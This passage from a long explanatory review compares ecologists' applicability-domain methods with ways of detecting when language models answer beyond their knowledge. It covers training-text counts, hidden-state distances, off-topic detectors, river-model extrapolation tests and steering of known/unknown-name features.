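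The dissimilarity index would be high for the swamp, but it uses only the nearest training case, so a site close to one odd sample gets the same index as a site equally close to one of a hundred similar samples. In materials science, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* by estimating the density of the training data. They place a small bump on each training case in predictor space and add the bumps together. The total is high where training cases crowd together and low around a lone outlier, and the method works even when the data form several separate clusters. On most of the data sets and models they tried, materials in low-density regions were chemically unlike the training materials, and the models made larger errors on them and gave inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

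Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that a domain has no unique definition. They tried four definitions, including chemical similarity to the training materials and prediction errors below a chosen limit. There is also no unique measure of distance. In their field, chemists' knowledge of which materials are related provides at least one independent check on the choice.

*Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the number of training cases within a threshold distance of the new case. The threshold is the one that defines the area of applicability, which the software now sets by default at the highest index among the training cases after removing outliers. A site with ten training cases within that distance scores 10, and a site outside the area scores 0.

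They tested the count on a virtual species, again an invented variable based on real European climate data. They trained one random forest on 100 randomly placed samples and another on 100 samples in ten clusters of ten, then compared both models' predictions with the true values in all 82,405 cells.

| | Random samples | Clustered samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-validation error | 0.05 | 0.11 |
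| True error, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Share of the map inside the area | 90% | 96% |
| True error inside the area | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| True error outside the area (worked out from the rows above) | about 0.3 | about 0.4 |
| Fit to true error, using the index (R²) | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Fit to true error, using the count (R²) | 0.74 | 0.71 |

With random samples, the cross-validation error was only half the true error for the whole map, because of the tenth of the map outside the area. The last two rows concern differences within the area. Schumacher and colleagues used the cross-validation results to fit two curves, one predicting the error from the index and the other from the count. The curve based on the count predicted the true errors clearly better, especially with clustered samples.

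This is good evidence that density gives information that distance alone does not, though it comes from a single invented species and one set of samples of each kind. The error estimated from the count was still much too high in parts of the clustered map. Schumacher and colleagues expect the relationship between the count and the error to be weaker where the inputs explain less of the outcome. One neighbour may be enough where conditions have little effect on the species, and many neighbours do not guarantee a good prediction. They also mapped the number of plant species across South America from 703 real samples. The predictions for the western Amazon relied on very few samples according to the count, even though the low index there suggested they were reliable. Nobody knows the true values for the whole rainforest, so this warning has not been tested.

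### Counting phrases and names in the training text

For a language model, the closest equivalent is to count how often the words of a question or an answer occur in the training text, which a few developers have published. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, built a searchable index of the 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the RedPajama models. They tested two of these models on three collections of questions. TriviaQA and NQ-Open ask for facts from memory, while CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer. For each question, they counted how often every run of one to five tokens occurred in the training text, along with key phrases such as "authors of Communist Manifesto". They made similar counts for the answers.

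Questions with more familiar wording got only slightly better answers. When used to flag wrong answers, the counts reached an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two collections that test memory. The question counts didn't help on CoQA, which makes sense because the passage supplies the information needed to answer. How often the answer itself occurred in the training text was a better sign there. The model's probabilities for its own words outperformed the counts on all three collections.

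Unexpectedly, very frequent answers to the memory questions were often wrong, apparently because the model had defaulted to stock phrases. Less frequent answers were more often the names of real people and things. In the species maps, by contrast, more training cases nearby generally meant smaller errors.

Adding the counts to the model's own probabilities helped a little. On test sets in which half the answers were wrong, a small decision tree classified 77.3% of TriviaQA answers correctly from the probabilities alone and 78.1% with the counts. On CoQA the figures were 71.2% and 72.8%. The larger gain on NQ-Open, from 58.8% to 72.7%, is harder to credit to the counts, because a plain cut-off on the model's probabilities already got 64.2% and results on that dataset varied widely from run to run. Some of the wrong answers that the counts helped to isolate consisted only of "Q:", the start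 of a new question, which a simple formatting check would also have found.

Zhang and colleagues also found that many ordinary phrases are missing from the training text. In NQ-Open, 21% of the four-token runs and 44% of the five-token runs did not occur anywhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens. One was "asked king to send him". A detector that treated unseen phrases as extrapolation would flag a large share of everyday questions, many of which the model can answer because the same facts appear in the training text in other words.

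Names vary less than phrases, so they are easier to count. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to decide when a model should look something up. It first counts how often the names in a question occur in a 4-trillion-token training text, and searches Wikipedia if the average is below 1,000. As the model writes, a small helper model extracts each claim as a pair of names with a relation between them, such as a film and its director. If the two names never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training text, the system searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one example, a model confidently gave the wrong director for a film. A method based on the model's confidence missed the error, but QuCo-RAG flagged it because that director and the film never appeared together in the training text.

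They tested this on OLMo-2, a family of models with public training text, using questions that require several facts. The share of exactly right answers was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. On one collection of questions, the medium-sized model rose from 29.7% to 41.7%. These results are for a whole system, including how it words its searches, so they do not show how well the counts alone separate right answers from wrong ones. Still, a pair of names is much closer to a fact than a run of four tokens is, and that probably contributed to the gains.

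Min and colleagues note that the evidence is lopsided. The model probably had no basis for connecting two names that never appear together, but a claim about names that do appear together may still be false. For example, a film and an actor can share hundreds of pages without the actor having directed it. Even the absence of shared pages is inconclusive, since a model that knows the birth years of two obscure painters can say who was older even if no page mentions both.

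### Distances inside the network

Without the training text, researchers can measure distances between hidden states instead. They collect a few hundred or a few thousand reference examples, run them through the network, and calculate how far a new example is from the reference group. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single number, it is how many standard deviations the new value is from the average. For several numbers it also takes account of correlations, so a tall, heavy person counts as less unusual than a tall person who is very light. In symbols,

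distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the new hidden state, μ is the average of the reference examples and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 warning scores, three of which measure distance or density in this way. They tested three models on four tasks, for a total of 12 settings. The tasks were short factual questions, long answers about Wikipedia topics, questions about things that do not exist, and work from supplied documents, such as summaries. The basic Mahalanobis distance and a version that subtracts the distance to a general background text were each among the five worst scores in 10 settings. The third score, which uses a more robust estimate of density, was among the five worst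 in 7.

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that these scores performed poorly because they measure whether an answer is typical of the reference examples. A made-up answer comes from the same model as the correct ones, so its hidden states need not be unusual. This fits what theory predicts for unknown birthdays. They add that the choice of reference examples and network layer may also have hurt performance.

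None of the 46 scores was reliable everywhere. On short factual questions, most of them did moderately or very well. On the supplied documents, most were close to guessing, and for one model the best score was the length of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. The ranking of the scores on one task was almost unrelated to their ranking on another, with agreement between 0.09 and 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The most consistent scores used the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, and one of those also compared several answers to the same question.

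The models were Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023 and far weaker than current ones. Agnimo and colleagues had little choice, because people had labelled the errors in the document task only for a fixed set of older models. The exact rankings may well be different today, but the group's explanation of why distance failed does not depend on the models' age, since newer models also produce their right and wrong answers by the same process.

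Part of the trouble may be that researchers commonly reduce a text to a single point by averaging the hidden states the network produces for each token. *AP-OOD* (2026) identifies this averaging as a key limitation. If one text has two tokens with hidden states of +1 and −1, and another has two tokens with hidden states of 0, the averages are identical even though the texts differ.

Distance can also rank texts backwards. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested whether hateful messages would be further than ordinary ones from a reference group of ordinary messages. It represented each message with nine numbers describing how its hidden states change from layer to layer. A classifier trained on labelled examples partly separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.644. Distance from the reference group, using the same numbers, scored 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

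A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the centre of the reference group is at 0, four ordinary messages are at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and four hateful messages are at 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The hateful messages average 1.5, so the group is off-centre, but they are bunched together and none is as far out as the ordinary messages at −3 and 3. If we compare each hateful message with each ordinary one and count ties as half, the hateful one is further out in only 44% of the pairs. Saghir found the same pattern in the real data. A measure based on the ten nearest reference examples reversed in the same way in a test on ironic tweets, so switching to something closer to the ecologists' version would not necessarily help.

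Saghir also shows that text length can inflate a detector's score. Another hidden-state score separated spam from normal text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length, so it had mostly been detecting length. Distance worked for some kinds of unusual text, including spam, where Saghir's own measure reached an AUROC of 0.848 among messages of similar length. But a user can't tell in advance which kind they will face.

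The strongest case for hidden-state distance comes from Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. They too found that the three scores did little better than chance when calculated from whole-answer averages. They then measured each token's distance separately instead, in every layer of the network, and used only tokens from correct answers as the reference group. They trained a simple regression to predict an answer's quality from these distances and the probability the model assigned to the answer.

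They scored each method by how much it improves the remaining answers when it rejects the most doubtful ones. On this scale 0 is as good as rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Answer probability alone | Distances plus probability, trained on the same test | Distances plus probability, trained on other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
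| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Distances therefore contain useful information. The doubling on MMLU is impressive, and the method adds only 5 to 8% to the computing time, whereas methods that ask the model to answer repeatedly multiply it. But in the last column, where the method had no examples from the test, it did worse than the plain probability on two of the four tests. A more cautious way of combining the scores avoided most of these losses, but Vazhentsev and colleagues still advise care outside the area of the training examples.

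A detector of extrapolation is of limited use if it extrapolates badly itself. The method also differs greatly from the dissimilarity index, and is in effect an error classifier that takes distances as inputs. It measures how closely an answer resembles other correct answers, so someone must first determine which answers are correct.

### Why the ecologists' method does not carry over

An ecologist who calculates the dissimilarity index has a list of inputs, a complete set of training cases, and measurements that are roughly right. Users of a general-purpose language model usually have none of these.

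The deepest problem is that there is no agreed space in which to measure distance. The choice matters for species maps too, where taking the logarithm of rainfall changes the area of applicability, but ecologists choose among a few sensible options and can weight each input by how much the model uses it. For text, the options include phrases, pairs of names, and hidden states from dozens of layers, averaged or taken token by token. The studies above show that this choice can determine whether greater distance goes with more errors, fewer errors or neither. One could pick the space in which distance best predicts error, as Vazhentsev and colleagues do, but that choice depends on the errors used to make it and can transfer poorly, as the last column of the table shows.

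A more practical obstacle is that the training data for general-purpose models are enormous and usually not public, as Vazhentsev and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore measure distance from a small reference group of their own instead. A message can be unlike that group even though the training data contain millions like it, as was probably the case with Saghir's hateful messages.

When a model's training text is secret, another model's public training text can partly substitute for it. Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's public text to decide when GPT-5-chat, whose training text is secret, should look something up. The share of exactly right answers was 8.7 percentage points higher than with the best alternative on one collection and 5.5 points higher on the other. They attribute this to the large overlap between texts that different developers gather from the web. The substitution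 should work best for facts that are widely available online. A pair of names missing from the public text may still appear in the secret text, for example in a licensed book.

Vazhentsev and colleagues add that a model may do badly on some tasks even within its training data, a problem that publishing the data would not fix. In a species map, every training case includes a measurement of what the modeller wants to predict. Thermometers and field surveys make errors, but each reading depends on the conditions at that place. A language model's training text is what people wrote, often copying one another, so it can cover a popular misconception as densely as a well-measured fact.

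*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this with tiny models and training text that mixed correct answers with an equal number of false ones. When the false answers all followed one consistent rule, the models rated the correct answer as more likely than a false one 47% of the time, which is about chance. When the false answers followed ten different rules, the figure was 90%. But each false rule was then only a tenth as common, and the correct answers' share of the total probability fell from 48% to 39%. The probabilities mostly reflected how often each answer appeared in the training text, and a popular myth is like the single consistent rule.

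Dense coverage in the training data can even cause an error when the question contains the right information. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how a frequent association in the training text can override a rarer one that the prompt favours. This is likely to happen with a famous riddle that has one detail changed, because the model has seen the original answer so many times. In such cases, finding a lot of similar training text should make a user more suspicious of the answer.

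So counts are useful mainly when they are low. If a name hardly occurs in the training text, or two names never occur together, that is a reason to look something up, but a high count doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

### Assistants with a fixed set of documents

The comparison works much better for an assistant that should answer only from a particular collection of documents, such as a clinic's guidance or a company's manuals. The operator has every document, can use one method throughout for turning text into numbers, and can have experts check the content. The operator also only has to decide whether the collection covers the topic.

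In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) built detectors for this purpose. A small separate network turns each document into 768 numbers, and principal component analysis finds the directions in which the documents differ most. The simplest detectors keep at most about 15 of these directions. The detector gives a new question the most common label among the labelled questions within a certain distance of it. If there are none, it treats the question as outside the collection. This method resembles Schumacher and colleagues' count of neighbours.

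They tested it on four data sets covering 16 subject areas, including a chatbot for questions about COVID-19 vaccines and a collection on drug and alcohol use. Half of the test questions were about the subject and half were about other subjects. The best version of this detector was right 88 to 99% of the time. The Mahalanobis distance, which did badly at recognising made-up answers, was right 80 to 99% of the time. It did better on this task because questions about other subjects are far from the documents, which made-up answers need not be.

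The same detector did worse on real hostile questions, scoring 76% on 201 messages from users of the forum 4chan who had once attacked the vaccine chatbot. Even that score may overstate how well it works. Three quite different detectors all scored exactly 76.6%, which suggests that they were rejecting nearly every message and that about three-quarters of the messages should have been rejected. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues confirm that most of the messages fell outside the boundaries of their distance-based detectors.

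They also compared a detector of this family with GPT-4o, which they asked to judge whether each question was on topic. On 300 questions, half of them from the 4chan attack, the detector made the right decision for 182 and GPT-4o for 215. The detector let through 102 of the 150 off-topic questions, and GPT-4o let through 61. But the detector is much faster, needing about 26 millionths of a second per question, while GPT-4o took more than three seconds. An operator could run the detector on every question and use GPT-4o only for doubtful cases.

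Letting an off-topic question through did not usually lead to a false answer. When people rated the vaccine chatbot's replies on a five-point scale, relevance fell from 4.71 for questions within the subject to 4.37 for those outside it, but correctness hardly changed, at 4.43 and 4.38. On drug and alcohol use, relevance fell from 3.03 to 2.31, and the drop in correctness was again too small to rule out chance. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, and their own training often covered questions that the document collection did not. The detector therefore measures whether the documents can support an answer, which is what the operator wants to know, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

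The most difficult questions are on the right subject but ask for something the documents leave out. A vaccine collection may explain the usual doses without covering a patient who has just had a kidney transplant. A question about that patient would be close to many documents and would probably pass a distance check. Most of the test questions were easier than this, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on real borderline questions may be lower. Distance can show an operator that a question about tax law does not belong in a vaccine chatbot, but a person or a system has to read the documents to check whether they answer the transplant question.

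## Experiments that push models beyond their data and look inside

A modeller may know that a case is far from the training data without knowing what the model will do with it. The direct way to find out is to give the model such cases and follow its calculations. River models are a good place to start because hydrologists have all the training data and can inspect every equation.

### A river model under invented storms

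Many hydrologists now predict river flow with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes weather records day by day and stores information from earlier days in memory cells. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained five LSTMs on ten years of records from 196 Swiss catchments. Each network has 64 memory cells and takes daily rainfall, temperature, sunshine and snow as inputs, plus 22 fixed attributes of the catchment.

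The networks achieved a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84 on five later years from the same rivers. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting the average flow every day. A conceptual model calibrated separately for each catchment scored 0.64.

Baste and colleagues then picked 201 very wet days in 25 of the catchments and replaced the recorded rain with amounts that the Swiss weather service expects only once in 50, 100 or 300 years. These invented storms lasted one, three or five days. They left the other inputs unchanged.

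Hydrologists express both rain and flow as a depth of water over the catchment, so the two can be compared directly. The largest flow in the training data was 183 mm in a day, during a flood in August 2005. Under the invented storms, the LSTMs never predicted more than 60 mm, which they reached with 304 mm of rain in one day. The wettest year on record in Switzerland had 4,173 mm of precipitation in total. Baste and colleagues tried 1,000 mm a day for several days, and the predicted flow still did not pass 60 mm.

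Any LSTM of this kind has a ceiling, which follows from simple arithmetic. In its last step the network multiplies each of its 64 internal outputs by a weight and adds them to a constant. Each output lies between −1 and 1, so

highest possible flow = constant + sum of the weights, ignoring their signs

With only two outputs, weights of 30 and −20 and a constant of 5, the ceiling would be 55 mm however hard it rained. For the Swiss networks, it averaged 73 mm. The training data contained 66 days with more flow than that, and each network trained on them 20 times. The networks could not reproduce even these floods, so extrapolation is only part of the problem.

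Those 66 days made up about 0.01% of the training data. Baste and colleagues suggest that fitting them might have made the networks less accurate on ordinary days, but they could not separate this explanation from other possible causes, such as noisy measurements. Whatever the cause, a case can be in the training data without giving the model real support.

The predictions also flattened well before the ceiling. The table compares the once-in-300-years storm with the once-in-50-years storm. The hybrid model in the last column combines an LSTM with a conceptual model.

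| One-day storms | Increase in rain | Increase in LSTM's predicted flow | Increase in hybrid model's predicted flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three events with the most runoff | 39% | 6% | 51% |
| The event with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments | 43% | 25% | 48% |

Hydrologists expect a larger share of each extra millimetre of rain to run off into the river as the ground fills with water, which is the opposite of what the LSTM did.

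To explain the flattening, Baste and colleagues looked at how the networks handled the rain internally. An LSTM updates each memory cell once a day:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new signal

Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the day's inputs and its own previous state. Suppose the old memory is 0.5, the forget gate is 0.9 and the new signal is 1. If the input gate is 0.8, the memory rises to 1.25. If the input gate is 0.02, the memory falls to 0.47, almost as if it had not rained.

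Researchers had previously blamed full memory cells, because the network passes each cell through a function that levels off at −1 and 1. Many more cells filled up in the three-day storms. But in the one-day storms, at most about 50 to 75% of the cells were full, and this share hardly changed as the rain increased, even at 1,000 mm. The gates were responsible instead. In most of these storms, the input gate kept the new rain out of the memory, or the forget gate discarded most of what the memory already held.

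### Adding water-balance equations or more data

In the hybrid model, the LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of a conceptual model each day instead of predicting the flow itself. The leaky tanks in these copies turn rain into flow. Water that enters a tank has to stay there, evaporate or drain, so the network cannot make it disappear. The LSTM inside the hybrid also levelled off under extreme rain, but the hybrid's predicted flow kept rising, to a maximum of 144 mm.

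The hybrid may still be wrong. Its flow rises almost in proportion to the rain because its tanks drain that way, whereas hydrological theory suggests a steeper rise. Nobody has measured these storms, so the experiment can show that the hybrid's response is more plausible, but not that it is accurate. On real data the hybrid was slightly worse than the LSTMs, so a modeller choosing by test scores would have picked an LSTM, even though its response flattens. The hybrid's median efficiency was 0.79, and on the 201 wet days with their real rainfall its typical error was 1.22 mm, against 1.08 mm for the LSTMs.

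Baste and colleagues also tried a larger network and more data.

| Network | Training data | Ceiling | Highest flow predicted | Highest flow in training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 cells (average of five networks) | Switzerland | 73 mm | 60 mm | 183 mm |
| 256 cells | Switzerland | 120 mm | 75 mm | 183 mm |
| 256 cells | Switzerland and United States | 194 mm | 110 mm | 299 mm |

Both changes helped. Adding the 531 American catchments seems to have helped more than adding cells, but the network in the last row also used fewer kinds of input. Each network's predictions still stayed far below the largest flood in its own training data. Penalising the largest errors more heavily in training raised the ceiling to about 101 mm, but predictions for the invented storms did not improve accordingly, and accuracy on ordinary flows fell.

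### Withheld floods

Other hydrologists have taken the largest floods out of the training data and tested the model on them. Baste and colleagues review two such studies, both of American rivers. Frame and colleagues (2022) found that an LSTM beat one of two conceptual models on the most extreme floods and was only slightly worse than the other. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2025) used the same set-up and found that a hybrid model did slightly better than the LSTM on these floods. They also found that the LSTM's predictions for these floods bunched together below a certain level, while the other models' predictions had a long tail of very high values.

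The two studies give different impressions mainly because they emphasise different things. An LSTM can have a fairly low average error on large floods and still be unable to predict a very large one. Withheld floods are the better evidence for choosing a model to predict floods somewhat bigger than those in its training data, because a gauge recorded what happened. But they can't test a model on floods larger than any on record. Withholding them also creates an artificial shortage of data, since no forecaster would discard the most informative floods before training a model.

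Invented storms have no such limit, and the 73 mm ceiling can be proved mathematically, without gauge measurements. But changing only the rain can create weather that would never occur, because the temperature and sunshine still belong to a milder day. This mismatch could cause some of the odd behaviour. Baste and colleagues reduced this risk by changing only days that were already very wet.

Asking a language model about an invented person is like testing a hydrological model with an invented storm. The language model's answer is easier to judge, because the right response is to say that the person does not exist, whereas nobody knows the true flow after 304 mm of rain at that gauge.

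### How image networks fall back on a default

The river model's predictions got stuck near the top of its range, but other networks' predictions drift towards an average. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls this the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction a network could make without using its input. For a network that sorts pictures into ten equally common classes, that prediction is 10% for each class. For a network that predicts people's ages from photographs, it is the average age in the training data, with a wide margin of error.

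Kang and colleagues trained the networks themselves, so they knew which pictures lay outside the training data. One network was trained only on upright handwritten digits and then had to classify rotated ones. Other tests moved from clean photographs to noisy ones, from photographs to sketches, or from skin images of patients in one country to those of patients in another. To measure how much the new pictures differed from the training pictures, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. It scores 0.5 if it can't and 1 if it always can. Across eight datasets, the higher this score was, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the constant.

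Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a fixed set of numbers called biases. Training shapes the weights to respond to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar picture contains fewer of these patterns, so the products are smaller, and they shrink further with each layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produce something close to the best prediction possible without seeing the picture.

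They also report exceptions. When they altered digits to cause errors, the network's predictions moved away from the constant. A network that predicted ages gave higher ages as the photographs got more speckled, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. In both cases the strange input still contained something that the weights responded to. Something similar may happen when a language model is given an invented name that resembles a real one.

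The evidence for text is weak. Only one of the eight datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews, consisted of text, and its shifted test set contained only reviews that the network had misclassified. A network's confidence is often lower when it is wrong, so its predictions for these reviews might have been closer to the constant even without a shift.

Not all networks fall back on a constant outside their data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a common simple type continues along a straight line when its inputs grow far beyond the training range, and concludes that this makes such networks do badly on most curved relationships. Suppose one has learned the squares of numbers up to 10 and continues from there at the slope it has reached, which is 20. For an input of 20 it would predict 300, but the right answer is 400. A modeller therefore has to know a network's design to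 predict what it will do outside its data.

If a network falls back on a constant output, developers can choose a safe one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: one point for naming the right class, minus four for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. With ten classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so abstaining is better than guessing. On four datasets, these networks abstained more and more as the pictures became less like the training data. Ordinary classifiers, trained without an abstain option, never did.

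### What a language model falls back on

A language model's fallback on unfamiliar questions seems to depend on its post-training. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied finetuning, the kind of post-training in which developers further train a base model on example answers or rewards. Some of these examples require facts that the base model never learned. The model can't recall these facts, but it can learn what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues predicted that the finetuned model would then give answers of that kind to any unfamiliar question.

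They tested this with Llama 2 7B. Its pre-training text is not public, so they used the base model's own failures to estimate what it did not know. For each trivia question, they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. Then they finetuned three versions of the model:

- The first learned the correct answer to every question. On unfamiliar new questions it mostly gave wrong answers.
- The second learned to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions and the correct answer to the rest. It increasingly said "I don't know" as new questions became less familiar.
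- The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but not specifically on unfamiliar questions. How often it said so did not depend on how familiar a question was.

The second and third versions saw equally many admissions of ignorance, so the number of examples can't explain the difference between them. The difference depended on whether the admissions were paired with questions that the base model could not answer. A test with multiple-choice questions gave a similar result. When the correct answers to all the unfamiliar training questions were B or C, the model moved towards an even split between B and C on new unfamiliar questions.

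Rewards had the same effect. In one experiment, a right answer earned two points and a wrong one lost three, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost three points, and abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

Long answers are harder, because a biography can mix facts that are familiar to the model with facts that aren't. Developers often train a second network, a reward model, to score such answers, but it can be wrong about unfamiliar claims too. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers by GPT-3.5 and another on answers by Llama 2 7B itself. GPT-3.5's answers contain many true claims that are unfamiliar to Llama, so the first reward model scored unfamiliar claims too highly. In Llama's own answers, such claims are mostly false, and the second reward model learned to give them lower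 scores.

In the biographies, 47% of the facts were true after ordinary finetuning, 53% after training with the first reward model, and 64% after training with the second, suspicious one. For plots of films and books, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with the suspicious reward model gave about as many true facts as the one trained with the first, and far fewer false ones. For *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the model with ordinary finetuning invented a small yellow dog and his owner Jimmy, while the one trained with the suspicious reward model mentioned only a series of short films with puppets.

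These results add a second cause of guessing to the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues identified. Finetuning a model on excellent expert answers may teach it to guess if the answers contain facts that the base model does not know. But the experiments used one small model, finetuned for one task at a time, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain what happens with partly familiar questions. Researchers can avoid estimating what a model knows by writing all of its training text themselves, as in the tests of tiny models on true and false answers described earlier. Such models are very different from a commercial assistant, though.

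Later work fits the idea that the fallback comes from training. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured which names different language models recognise. Some usually answered "unknown" for obscure names, while others always produced a confident biography. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared ways of matching finetuning data to a model's knowledge and tested the results on questions with false premises or invented concepts. One version declined far more of these unanswerable questions than the others. It also declined most often on a separate test of factual accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from general caution.

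### Features for known and unknown names

A network must carry some signal about which questions it can answer if it is to decline the right ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for that signal in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of hidden states, and many of them each respond to a single recognisable concept.

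Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active for "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active for "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist, and for "20 Angry Men". The same two features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. On 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown-name feature was active more often, as expected.

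They then changed the hidden states directly, a method called steering. Raising the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma model decline nearly every question about unknown names, and even questions about a famous player. Raising the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger models. Later parts of the network seem to retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and raising the unknown-name feature seems to work partly by reducing this attention.

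The features came from the base model, before developers had trained it to decline anything. Post-training may therefore connect an existing signal to the words "I don't know", which would explain why Llama 2 7B could learn to produce them at the right times.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, appears to have a similar mechanism, in which declining is the default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active for almost any question to the assistant, and features for known names and answers suppress it. The model names Michael Jordan's sport but declines to name one for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Increasing the activity of the known-answer features makes it name a sport for Batkin, apparently at random.

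This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked for one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-name features, and turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer. Counting how often a name occurs in the training text has the same weakness.

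A better detector would respond to the missing fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature is active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It provides a warning before the model starts to answer, but it misses many errors.

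### Whether models use these features

Steering can push a feature to values that no real question produces, so it may change a model's behaviour through mechanisms the model does not normally use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) checked this for the smallest Gemma model. They confirmed that the two features separate known from unknown names, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. They then raised the unknown-name feature in different ways and counted how often the model declined to answer questions about unknown names.

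| Change to the unknown-name feature | Change in share of questions declined |
| --- | --- |
| Very large increase, from the name to the end of the question | +46 points |
| Increase to a similarly extreme value, at the last token of the name only | +12 points |
| Increase to a high value that real questions do produce, at the same token | +1.5 points, which could be chance |

The first row repeats the published method, which raised the share from 33% to 79%. Much of the drop in the effect to 12 points probably comes from changing one token instead of many, while the further drop to 1.5 points comes from staying within the natural range. Natural values might have had a larger effect if Che and Li had changed several tokens. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat this feature as the switch that controls refusals.

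A second test used questions that name the same thing in two ways, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. The model was right 11.2 percentage points more often with the common name. Copying the entire hidden state from the common-name question into the abbreviated one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-name feature lowered it by 0.2 points. The information the model needed was at that place in the network, but not in this feature.

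Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap. They asked the same Gemma model about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. A simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states separated the two groups perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. It did not decline to answer more often when they amplified one feature that responds to unrecognised names, even 50-fold. It declined less often when they moved its hidden states along the line that best separated real from invented names.

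Galeone and colleagues found another direction that encourages refusals, based on the words that usually begin them. It was almost at right angles to the direction that detects invented names. They caution that the angle does not predict whether steering will work, since they found similar angles for behaviour they could steer easily. A mixture of the two directions worked better than the detecting direction alone. On the harder questions, about plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora", the mixture raised refusals from 13% to 60% and made the model wrongly decline only about 2% of questions about real things.

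The perfect detection score may reflect the fact that a name like Norlandia looks invented. But one part of the network also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.99, which suggests that the signal doesn't depend only on names looking invented. It is unclear whether either result holds for current commercial models, because the largest model in these two studies had 9 billion parameters. Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication by Caio Vicentino on a Qwen model, in which steering one feature did not make the model's confidence more accurate and removing several features increased hallucination.

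A feature does not have to control anything to be useful as a warning. An operator with access to the hidden states could read the signal and send doubtful questions to a search engine or a person. Steering failures matter more to developers who hope to stop hallucination by turning one feature up. For operators, the bigger worry is a misleading signal, as in the Karpathy case.

### Tracing errors to components

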